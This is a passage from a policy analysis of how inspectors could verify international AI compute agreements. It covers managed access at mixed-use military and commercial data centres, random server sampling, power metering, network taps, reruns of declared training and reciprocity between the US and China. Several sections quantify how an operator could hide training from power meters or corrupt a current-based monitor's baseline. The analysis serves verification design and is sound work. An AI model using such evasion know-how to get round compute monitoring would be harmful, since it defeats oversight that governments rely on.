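The requesting state draws the first perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security enclosure. A host that objects may propose a wider perimeter, as long as it contains the whole original area. The two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter becomes final. The host must still give access within the original perimeter by the 108-hour deadline.

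A host may want a wider perimeter to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they watch the exits. It may also want a larger search area, which would give it more places to hide things. A team that already knows which building it wants can accept the wider perimeter and save time, but a team that doesn't could spend most of its 84 hours looking for the right one.

Under the rule about security enclosures, the fencing at Fort Bliss would determine whether a request had to include the military portion. If one fence surrounded both that portion and Carlyle's commercial halls, a requesting state could not draw a line around the commercial halls alone, and the Army would have to negotiate access to the military portion. Separate fences would let the two governments confine a dispute to the commercial side. The Army would probably prefer that, but the inspecting party would need another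 way to find out whether servers had moved between the two sides.

Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they may photograph vehicles that leave and search them under managed access, but they may not search people or departing private cars. During a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors could check only the large trucks and tankers. At a data centre, inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a truck full of racks but would probably miss a single server in a car. A finished model can fit on storage drives small enough for a coat pocket.

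### Keeping AI compute away from secret work

Harack and colleagues advise governments to avoid putting AI compute beside sensitive sites where possible. They argue that an inspector learns little of value from walking past AI racks but may learn a great deal from walking past an advanced weapon or the newest industrial equipment. A data centre is therefore fairly easy to open to visitors unless something more secret is nearby.

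Scher and Thiergart give the same advice in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect inspections and chip tracking to be much harder on military installations because the risk of leaking sensitive information is greater there. They rate separation as highly feasible within one to two years. They also recommend keeping AI out of buildings that do other heavy computing, because a meter on the whole building could not distinguish the two loads.

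Armed forces have reasonable objections to housing their chips separately from commercial ones. A separate military data centre cannot share a commercial site's power plant and guards, and it is easier for an enemy to identify. But a government that puts military and commercial chips together will have to give inspectors less access to both or accept more risk to its secrets.

Governments can still reduce the problem at a shared site. The Air Force's plan to move base fences would give a tenant's staff their own entrance, which inspectors could also use. Each hall could have its own power feed, cooling loop and network connection, so that instruments outside the military part could measure what goes into it. Cameras and seals on connecting doors would help show whether anyone had moved servers between halls. The host could also plan a visitors' route that avoids the military entrance.

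All of this is cheaper to arrange before construction. The Dugway lease is still unsigned, so the Army could use it to require separate halls and utilities. At an older site, the host may have to rely on temporary walls and covers, and perhaps close the military hall during visits.

### Routes and covered equipment

When the team arrives, the host gives a briefing and a map of all structures, and may point out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan listing the areas they want to see. They must consider the host's suggested changes but do not have to follow its preferred route. A fixed route protects more secrets, but it also lets a dishonest host know where inspectors will not look.

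The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The host may also ask the team to choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The host has a right to protect national security but may not use that right to hide a violation.

A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover or let the team look into a room from the doorway. At an AI site, the host could restrict access to the military hall but offer records of chip deliveries, share readings from the hall's power meter, or let one inspector walk through with the equipment labels covered. These alternatives would protect the host's work, but they would give inspectors much better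 evidence of the number of chips than of what the chips had computed.

Logging off computers would hinder AI inspectors at a mixed-use site, as it would under the American nuclear protocol. An AI agreement should let the host cover screens, whiteboards and cable labels but require it to leave the servers on.

Nuclear managed access gives the host fewer grounds for restrictions. Under the model Additional Protocol, a state can request them to prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that Germany also wanted to cover classified information, but the negotiators left it out after the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. They also dropped "national security" after Australia warned that governments would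 interpret the term differently.

The restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The negotiators understood that the agency would decide what was necessary. Under the chemical convention, the inspection team and the host negotiate the extent of access. A defence ministry would prefer the chemical rule for a military computing hall. The nuclear rule would suit the commercial halls, where the host has fewer legitimate secrets and a broad security exception would mostly help an operator that was breaking the agreement.

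Neither the protocol nor the record of its negotiation explains how the two sides should work out restrictions when inspectors give only two hours' notice. The chemical convention partly avoids this problem through facility agreements, which set the terms for particular declared sites in advance. A similar agreement for each mixed-use data centre would save hours of argument. It would need regular revision as the operator replaced equipment, and it should let inspectors choose which racks to examine.

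### Practice inspections at sensitive sites

Governments can test these terms on their own sites before they sign an agreement. Britain carried out six practice challenge inspections at government-owned facilities over two years while negotiators were drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Hansard (1990), the British parliamentary record, officials wanted to find out whether they could demonstrate compliance and still protect national security, particularly at sensitive sites. The United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) reported the results to the negotiators.

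For the workshop that Tucker recorded, John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summarised the lessons of trial inspections at government sites. The main finding was that officials could allow some form of access to every building, however sensitive, if they prepared it carefully. Hosts gained credibility by answering openly when security was not a concern, and by looking up answers they did not know instead of guessing. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors felt led and became suspicious.

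One British exercise went badly because of the observer. The convention lets the requesting state send an observer who watches the inspection but does not belong to the team. The host may refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. In the exercise, the person playing the observer had instructions to gather intelligence, so the host confined him to a small room. He responded by calling a press conference and accusing the host of concealing essential information. The workshop concluded that an observer needs enough access to vouch for the inspection.

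These exercises are good evidence that a host can protect secrets during a visit, but weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheating government, since the hosts were testing their own procedures. The trials various countries held by 2002 also used teams of only about ten people, and a large military site could need several times as many.

Britain and Norway have practised visits to nuclear weapon facilities. UKNI (2012), a report by their joint initiative, describes several managed-access exercises since 2007, including one in Norway in June 2009. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host in that exercise, and Britain supplied the inspectors. The United States and China could run a similar exercise in an ordinary commercial data centre, with one hall standing in for a military one. Their officials could then argue over the inspectors' routes and what to cover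 without risking real secrets.

### Instruments, records and interviews

The host and the inspecting party both have reason to distrust equipment that the other supplies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors bring their own equipment from an approved list. If the host insists on examining every item at the airport, this can take four to six hours. If photographs are needed, the host's staff may take them, and each side gets a print. In 2002 the OPCW permitted only instant film because digital images were too easy to alter.

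The main chemical instrument, which identifies compounds in a sample, has software that can hide part of the result from the user. At the strictest of five settings, it shows only whether a banned chemical is present. This protects the host's commercial secrets, but the analyst cannot see how well the sample matched or whether the machine is working properly. Tucker's participants preferred to turn this feature off and let the host watch every analysis. Inspectors of AI facilities would face a similar choice with any meter that showed only "within the limit". A host might accept fuller readings if its own engineers were present and the data stayed in the building.

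An agreement can permit a fixed list of instruments or leave room for new ones. In the nuclear negotiations, several states wanted a veto over any new technique on their territory. Germany objected that inspectors would then have different powers in different countries. The negotiators decided that, at most locations, the IAEA could use a new technique only after its governing board had agreed to it and the agency had consulted the state. Chips change quickly, so an AI inspectorate would need a similar procedure. Without one, either government could block every new instrument, and the permitted ones would soon be out of date.

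Inspectors can also check records. Chemical inspectors compare production logs with purchase orders, invoices and overtime sheets, and look for figures that don't fit the site's stated purpose. A team inspecting an AI site could compare job logs with electricity bills, chip deliveries and repair records. The host can let the team read complete logs, show selected entries, or keep the logs closed and answer questions about them. Complete logs are the best evidence but could reveal customers, projects and research methods. If the host shows only selected entries, the inspectors should choose which ones.

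Operators could also seal their logs in advance. Harack and colleagues discuss an arrangement for AI-enabled weapons in which the owner regularly sends out sealed records and opens them much later. A data centre operator could do the same by sending the inspecting party a hash of each day's job log. This would reveal nothing at the time, but inspectors who arrived months later could tell whether anyone had altered or deleted a log. They would still need other evidence that the log was accurate when the operator made it.

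Interviews can fill gaps in the records. Tucker's participants thought staff might say more in an informal conversation than in a formal interview, though an employee at a classified site takes a personal risk in either case. The team also needs its own speakers of the local language. During a practice inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. The OPCW did not recruit specialists in computer forensics, who would have to make up much of an AI team.

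### How many servers to check

Inspectors who cannot examine every server can check some at random. If a fraction *p* of the servers break the rule, the chance that *n* checks miss all of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For inspectors checking servers at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that breaks the rule, the chance of finding none has to be no more than 0.05. If 1% of the servers break the rule, 299 checks are enough, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If 5% do, 59 checks are enough.

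| Share of servers breaking the rule | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a large hall and inspectors who always recognise an offending server when they check it. If they recognise such a server only half the time, they need 598 checks instead of 299.

A hall with 100 megawatts of power can run about 830 Blackwell racks, which hold some 15,000 servers with four chips each. If two inspectors take 15 minutes to find a server, read its serial number and compare it with the declaration, checking 299 servers would take them about 75 hours. In a challenge inspection, each inspector would actively inspect for roughly eight hours in every 24, or 28 hours in an 84-hour visit, so three pairs could finish in time.

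The method works well against large violations but poorly against small ones. If a forbidden training run used half the hall, inspectors would probably find it within five checks, provided they could tell what a server was doing. But even one percent of this hall is about 600 Blackwell chips, equal to some 1,500 H100s, which is more than 90 times the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. If only two servers were in violation, the team would have to check nearly four-fifths of the hall to have a 95% chance of detecting the violation. An agreement with limits that strict would need a complete count.

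Random selection also suits some places better than others. In the workshop's imaginary case, the host let inspectors into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room held the evidence, the inspectors had only a one in three chance of entering it. Some participants thought the team should first have walked through the building with all the doors open and then picked five rooms. They considered random selection most useful for places that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as storage bunkers. It would therefore suit rows of identical racks, but inspectors should choose offices and control rooms themselves because these differ in layout and purpose.

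If all the offending servers are in a closed area, inspectors will find none of them, however many servers they check in the open halls. A sample from the open halls also cannot support any conclusion about the closed area. The inspectors would instead have to measure what crosses the closed area's boundary, such as electricity, heat and network traffic. They would also need a ban on moving servers across that boundary during the visit.

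### The joint report

If the two governments must agree on a single report, they are less likely to argue later about what the inspectors saw. But the host can then bargain over awkward findings or refuse to sign. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors write the report and the host comments on the draft. The host can ask the OPCW not to further circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. OPCW staff adopt the host's changes where possible but make the final decision. All member states receive the report, while the detailed evidence stays in an appendix at the OPCW.

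The IAEA has 60 days to tell a state what it did there. If it had raised a question with the state, it reports the results within 30 days of establishing them. It gives its overall conclusions once a year. That pace may be adequate for nuclear material, but a forbidden training run could be over within weeks, so an AI agreement would need something closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention's 72-hour preliminary report.

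Under a bilateral agreement, the two sides could sign a short factual record at the end of each day and write their conclusions separately. The record would cover when the inspectors entered, what they counted, what they asked to see, and what the host refused or offered instead. The chemical inspectors must likewise assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, and whether it was enough to do their job.

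Tucker's participants warned against expecting a report to contain proof of a violation, since a guilty government would probably keep inspectors out of the building that held the proof. They added that failing to find proof does not show that a country is complying. After a visit to a site like Fort Bliss, an accurate report might state that the team checked 299 randomly chosen servers in the commercial halls and found no violation. It might add that the team would probably have found one if at least 1% of the servers in those halls had been in violation, and that it could draw no conclusion about the military hall.

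## Checking computing use without reading the work

Inspectors who are barred from entering a military computing hall, or from reading its records, could still learn something about it from instruments. An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. Weapons laboratories developed the idea for nuclear warheads, and several groups are now designing an equivalent for AI chips.

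*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into two tasks for inspectors: confirming that the declared computing was what the operator said it was, and confirming that the chips did nothing else. Rerunning declared work helps with the first, and chip counts and power readings help mainly with the second, so most designs combine several methods. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, provides for declarations of each workload, reruns to check them, and power, heat and network measurements.

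### Counting and sealing chips

Inspectors can count the chips in a hall, record their serial numbers, and put tamper-evident seals on the racks, doors and cable openings. They learn how many chips the hall contains and whether anyone has broken a seal, but not what the chips are used for. The agreement has to specify which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips, and leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

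Inspectors learn a military hall's capacity from the count and may learn its suppliers from the labels. Sealing is still compatible with classified work, because the host can allow the count before secret work begins, when the racks hold no data, and inspectors afterwards need only check seals on the outside. Sealing works best for chips that the owner has agreed to switch off. In a running hall, technicians regularly replace failed servers, so inspectors would have to watch each replacement or count again.

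Seals also cause practical trouble. In the June 2009 exercise in Norway, the British inspectors stuck glitter to each seal, photographed the random pattern, and later compared the photographs. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports that the comparison was very effective. But some seals peeled off painted walls, the many seals took a long time to apply and check, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal.

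### Metering power

A meter on a hall's power feed measures how much electricity the hall draws from moment to moment. It can sit outside the wall, so it suits a classified hall. A rival could still learn from the readings when the hall is busiest, how often it breaks down, and whether activity rises in a crisis. Releasing only monthly totals would hide most of this.

A power meter outside a facility shows inspectors the total load but little about its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A machine like El Capitan might use much the same total power over a year whether it ran warhead simulations or trained an AI model.

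Inspectors might at least hope to convert electricity into a number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how well this would work against an operator who tries to deceive them. They start from the relation

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀,

where *P* is the power draw, *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy that each operation uses, and *P*₀ is everything else, such as cooling and idle equipment. If *r* were fixed, inspectors could calculate *F* from the meter. But *r* depends on the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a power meter shows none of them.

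Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's maximum capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. Their measurements on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, gave a share of 1.16 in the worst case. The share can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a type of arithmetic that the chip does faster than the declared type. There may be no real schedule of work that reaches 1.16, but one designed to evade the meter could hide at least 0.41. The share fell to 0.059 under the most restrictive assumptions, in which inspectors could rerun the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions.

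The table applies these shares to the 100-megawatt hall discussed earlier, whose 71,000 H100s can perform at most 6.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day. It assumes that H100s behave like A100s, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| What inspectors have | Share they cannot rule out | Hidden operations a day | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter, theoretical worst case | 1.16 | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 days | 14 days |
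| Power meter, deceptive schedule | 0.41 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 40 days |
| Power meter, reruns and operating conditions | 0.059 | 3.6 × 10²³ | 28 days | 9 months |

Inspectors with only a meter could not rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations in 40 days, which is about as fast as the hall could complete one openly. Reruns would make a limit of 10²⁶ much easier to enforce, but in about three days the hall could still secretly pass 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Reruns also require access to the work itself, which a defence ministry will be least willing to give.

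Rapid fluctuations in the current reveal more about the type of work than the total does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier studies in which software learned from labelled examples to distinguish training from other work with 97% and 98% accuracy. When the work was disguised in some ways the software had not seen before, detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other. A second test in the latter study raised detection back to at least 98%.

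Kimpson tried the reverse approach on a single H200, a successor to the H100. He clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering prompts. Software then flagged any current that did not resemble those recordings. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

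The false-alarm rate is useful because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no published figure in April. At one alarm per 8.8 hours, a hall with a sensor on each of 71,000 chips would produce about 8,000 false alarms an hour. However, the rate is based on a single alarm, which is too little data to establish it. Inspectors could also ignore alarms that did not occur on many chips at once. Kimpson used a small model, with 168 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the result may not hold for large training runs.

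The method depends on a complete and honest recording of permitted work. If the recording omits something the chip normally does, the alarm sounds almost constantly and inspectors can tell that something is wrong. But if someone has corrupted the recording, the monitor may miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the monitor with a known training run, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every failure. They would therefore need to supervise the recording and know what was running, which is realistic in a commercial hall but hardly in a classified one.

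Detailed power readings might also reveal secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. A host would have good reason to keep rapidly sampled readings of electrical current behind an information barrier, even if it published the hall's total consumption.

### Recording traffic

A large training run requires chips to exchange data constantly, and its operator has to bring in training data and usually take out the finished model. Devices called network taps can copy the traffic on internal or external cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable that connects a site to the outside world.

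Each tap would calculate a hash of every batch of traffic, using the same kind of short string as the sealed declarations. The inspecting party would receive only the hashes. The host would keep the original traffic and could later prove that any part of it was unaltered. The taps would also standardise the timing and some technical labels of the traffic so that nobody could hide messages in them.

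The hashes don't reveal the contents of the traffic, but their number and timing might show how busy the site is. The archive is a larger risk to secrecy, because the host must keep readable copies of its traffic for as long as the agreement requires. A rival that broke into the archive could learn far more than the inspectors were meant to see.

Taps could work at the boundary of a classified hall, since the host would not have to show anyone the traffic at the time of recording. Taps on external cables make it hard to get the results of secret computing out, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the taps do not directly prevent the computing itself. This safeguard is weaker at a military site, where the people who use a model may work inside the perimeter.

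The design assumes that guards or sensors keep any traffic from bypassing the taps. It focuses on sites that answer customers' requests. To monitor training, inspectors would need a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on the much busier cables between chips, and they could probably record only random samples of that internal traffic.

### Rerunning declared work

Recorded traffic is much better evidence if inspectors can repeat some of the computing and check whether the results match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, describes a system that combines network taps with such reruns. The reruns would take place inside the host's data centre, on a small cluster that is isolated from other networks and that both governments would help secure.

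The cluster would contain at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party, and one by a third party. All the systems would receive the same data and rerun the same work, and no result would leave the cluster unless their outputs matched.

Building a fast AI chip that even one of the governments fully trusts would be difficult, so Cankaya proposes pairing ordinary AI chips with a much simpler trusted device. The device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the host's declared answer. The chips compute their own answer, and the device compares it with the declared one. Rigged chips could not copy the declared answer because they would never have received it.

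The reruns have to be exact. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The host therefore has to record the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many items each chip processed at once. Cankaya argues that other hardware can then reproduce the original result exactly.

Inspectors would learn only whether the sample passed. But their government's computer would handle the host's model and data during the check, so a leak would do serious damage. Cankaya warns that even a few bits of information could matter. At present, American secrecy law would also be an obstacle to giving a foreign government's computer the contents of a classified workload. For now, the method suits commercial halls. In a classified hall, cleared domestic auditors could run the same checks, but a foreign government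 would have to trust them.

Cankaya's alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way for the host to prove that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The host's own machines would produce the proof, so no foreign computer would process the data. That would suit classified work much better, but the method is slow. In one demonstration, an A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) through a model with 13 billion parameters. The chip could do the original computation in under a second.

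### Security features inside chips

Some AI chips can already check that their software carries an approved signature, encrypt the data they are processing, and issue a signed statement about the code they ran. With the right software, a chip could issue a signed statement that a training run had stayed below a computing limit. The inspecting party would see only that statement, though a series of statements could reveal when the operator changed its software or started new projects.

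In principle, on-chip monitoring is the best method for a classified workload, because the data never leave the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says on-chip features could offer the clearest view of how chips are used, but it finds severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. China would have to trust reports generated by chips that American companies designed, and the United States would have the same difficulty with Chinese chips. The report adds that owners might have to replace insecure chips. Taps and power sensors, by contrast, could work with chips already in use.

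### One training run from record to result

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations. A company in the commercial part of a mixed-use site declares a 20-day run on 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run will take about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is within the limit. Cankaya explains his system with the example of a customer sending a request to a finished model, but a training run could go through similar steps if the perimeter enclosed the whole cluster.

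Before the run starts, the company gives the other government a hash of a description of its code and training data, so that any later change to the description can be detected. During the run, taps hash the traffic that enters and leaves the cluster, while a meter records the cluster's electricity use. The host recalculates each hash to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It also keeps the original traffic, saves copies of the partly trained model, and writes an index that links the hashes to stages of the run.

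The inspecting party then chooses parts of the record at random and sends its choices to the jointly secured cluster over a one-way link. The host supplies the matching traffic, the saved copies of the model and the technical details needed to rerun the training. The three computer systems first check that this material matches the hashes. Each then repeats the selected training steps and compares the result with the next saved copy.

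If the run had 100,000 steps, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of detecting a record in which 1% of the steps were false. Repeating those 300 steps would take about 2 × 10²² operations, or at least nine days on a system of 64 H100s. The jointly secured cluster would contain three such systems.

The systems also add up the operations in all the declared steps and compare the total with the limit and the electricity record. If everything matches and all three agree, the cluster releases a pass message. The host retransmits it through its own equipment to remove any hidden signal, and the inspecting party checks that the host has not changed the message.

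A failed check can mean several things. If the host cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three systems disagree, no result leaves the cluster and both governments investigate. Cankaya leaves the rules for that investigation to negotiators but warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating.

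Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The company in this example should therefore submit samples every few days during the run, and the jointly secured cluster would need more chips to keep up.

### Trust in the equipment

The host worries that an inspector's device might secretly transmit what it measures. The inspecting party worries that a device the host built, or had time to alter, might show a pass regardless of what it measures. Taking the device apart does not fully reassure either side, because researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope could hardly detect. According to Cankaya, specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics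 that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

His design tries to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. Any part they must both rely on would be simple, such as a glass fibre that splits a beam of light in two. One beam carries the message to the inspecting party, and the other lets the host see the same message. For everything else, each side relies on its own computer, and the two sides compare results.

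This would meet part of Daley's demand that the host be able to check what inspectors collect and keep. The host could see every hash a tap produced and every result that left the jointly secured cluster. Checking what an inspector's computer had kept would be harder. Cankaya describes filling a machine's memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else, and then testing that the data are there. He estimates that this would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives.

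Researchers have barely begun to measure leakage. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced the information disclosed in six narrow verification tasks, but says the work does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. He wants tests that cover what someone could learn by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data.

### The British and Norwegian trials

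Britain and Norway faced the same problem of trust when they began to develop an information barrier for nuclear warheads in 2007. Inspectors needed evidence that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the weapon's design. The two countries agreed on one design for the barrier, and each built a prototype.

The device had a radiation detector and an electronic unit that compared the reading with the host's declaration. A green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the data. It used standard commercial parts in separate modules, so the host could swap a module at the inspectors' request and let them examine the one it had removed.

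During the exercise in June 2009, inspectors used the barrier four times on containers of radioactive cobalt, a safe substitute for the weapons-grade plutonium they supposedly held. The barrier confirmed the declared material each time, and the host was satisfied that it had protected its secrets. Norway and the United Kingdom reported that both teams were highly confident they had met their obligations, "despite obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the host's security.

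The exercise showed that a host and a visitor could use such a device together, but it provided much less evidence about how the device would perform if the host cheated. The participants only pretended to check the equipment for tampering, and the host supplied everything used in the secure area. The barrier also couldn't establish that the object entering the process was a real weapon, which specialists call the initialization problem.

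In later tests on real plutonium, in 2012, the team took the barrier to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured samples of hundreds of grams with European inspectors present. The barrier checked whether the ratio of two types of plutonium exceeded an agreed threshold. The team then improved the analysis and tested it on internationally recognised standard samples in 2014. By then the barrier could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, according to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015).

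The two governments still called it a research tool and expected it to be difficult to use in a real inspection. They wrote two versions of the software in different programming languages to find out which was easier to authenticate. They concluded that designing equipment jointly can help both sides trust it, especially if they first agree in detail on what it should do.

Treaties have added little experience with verifying warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that agreements between Washington and Moscow have concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads. The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

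An AI information barrier would be harder to make work than the British and Norwegian device, which checked one physical property with a small electronic unit. A jointly secured cluster would have to run large, changing programs on thousands of components. It would also have its own initialization problem, because a successful rerun shows that a record is consistent, but inspectors still need physical evidence that the record came from the chips in the hall and covers everything those chips did.

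### What is ready

In July 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judged that operators could probably get around both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers made substantial progress. Engineers still had to develop suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, small clusters that both sides could secure, and software to check the evidence. The paper considered whistleblower programmes and staff interviews more readily available because they need no new technology, although nobody knows how well they would work.

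The 2026 designs are more specific. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their traffic recorder to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. Cankaya wants a complete system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are design goals, and his paper leaves open how to install the taps securely and power them.

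Some teams have begun testing on hardware. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps and reruns on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement should produce better evidence than a company's demonstration of its own product.

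A 100-megawatt hall would have hundreds of racks, and neither project tests a classified hall. For a site like Fort Bliss, the most practical first trial would be to rerun samples from Carlyle's commercial halls and put only seals and a power meter at the boundary of the military portion. The inspecting party could use the meter to set a rough limit on military computing, but would have to accept not knowing what the military chips were doing.

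## How reciprocity affects acceptance

The US Army would find it easier to accept Chinese seals and a Chinese power meter at Fort Bliss if American inspectors could install the same equipment at a military computing site in China. Reciprocity means each side accepts inspection terms comparable to those it imposes. Some governments have admitted inspectors in exchange for trade or technology instead, but rivals of similar strength usually insist on reciprocity. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, China's Foreign Ministry described US-China relations as based on "mutual respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Ynet's *US and China move to ease tensions with tariff cuts*. The summit produced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but no inspections.

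### What the two sides could make equal

The number of visits is the easiest term for negotiators to equalise. New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, according to a briefing by Voice of the People, an American group that surveys the public on policy. Both governments can count visits, and either can show its legislature that it conducted as many as it hosted.

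The two sides could also agree to open the same kinds of site, but this is difficult because countries organise their defence computing differently. China may have no private campus on leased army land to match Fort Bliss. Its armed forces could rent computing from state-backed companies, and a treaty might count those companies' data centres as civilian. A category such as "any site that sells computing to the armed forces" would be fairer than one based on who owns the land.

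Equal intrusiveness means that inspectors on both sides may do the same things, such as photograph racks, read logs or question staff. The same permissions can still give one side more information than the other. An American engineer could discuss ordinary commercial work fairly freely, while a Chinese engineer might fear prosecution under China's secrecy laws. But Chinese officials could order a state-backed operator to admit inspectors, while American officials might need a warrant.

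Each side also needs an institution that can handle inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, though it lists eight Chinese ministries and agencies, including the armed forces, with an interest in the matter. Until Beijing has such a body, American officials would not know whose signature on an inspection report could bind the other agencies.

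Governments care most about equal value, meaning that each side gives away secrets worth about as much as those it learns, but they have no good way to measure it. The September summit's trade deal included $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts on different products for each side, such as seafood and medical equipment for one and toys for the other. Trade negotiators could compare those lists in dollars, but there is no such unit for the secrets revealed by inspecting a rival's computing hall.

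### An example with ten visits each

Suppose country A has 100 AI sites and country B has 20. Both have the same total computing power, split equally among their sites. Each government may visit ten of the other's sites a year and picks them at random.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 100 | 20 |
| Visits received in a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that inspectors visit a particular site | 10% | 50% |
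| Share of the country's computing that inspectors see | 10% | 50% |

If each country hides a forbidden training run at one site, A's inspectors are five times as likely as B's to visit that site. They also learn the layout of half of B's computing, which would be useful in a war. B could reasonably ask for a quota based on the number of sites. At 20% of sites a year, A would receive 20 visits and B four, and each country's inspectors would have a one in five chance of visiting the other's hidden site. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe similarly set each country's quota as a percentage of the military units and sites it had declared.

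Now suppose that A is six months ahead because of a secret training method, and that each visit has a 5% chance of revealing it. Over ten visits, the chance that B learns the method is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

B has no comparable method to lose. Under the proportional quota, A would receive 20 visits and its risk would rise to 64%. The quota would therefore equalize detection but widen the gap in the risk of losing secrets. A can defend ten visits each as reciprocal, and B can defend 20% each as reciprocal too.

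Reducing what a visit reveals helps more than changing the quota. If covering equipment and using information barriers cut A's risk of losing its method to 1% per visit, 20 visits would carry a total risk of 18%, less than half the risk from ten visits at 5% each. These probabilities are invented, and a real government would have to guess its own.

Quotas do not help if a country thinks its lead will last. Daley argues that a government expecting a durable and decisive advantage from AI would have little reason to join even a reciprocal monitoring agreement, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. He considers an agreement plausible only if neither side is sure of staying ahead. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, similarly argues that China would gain from limits on AI that slow everyone else down, because it is behind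 in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them.

### Reciprocal inspections that governments accepted

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched the trucks leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

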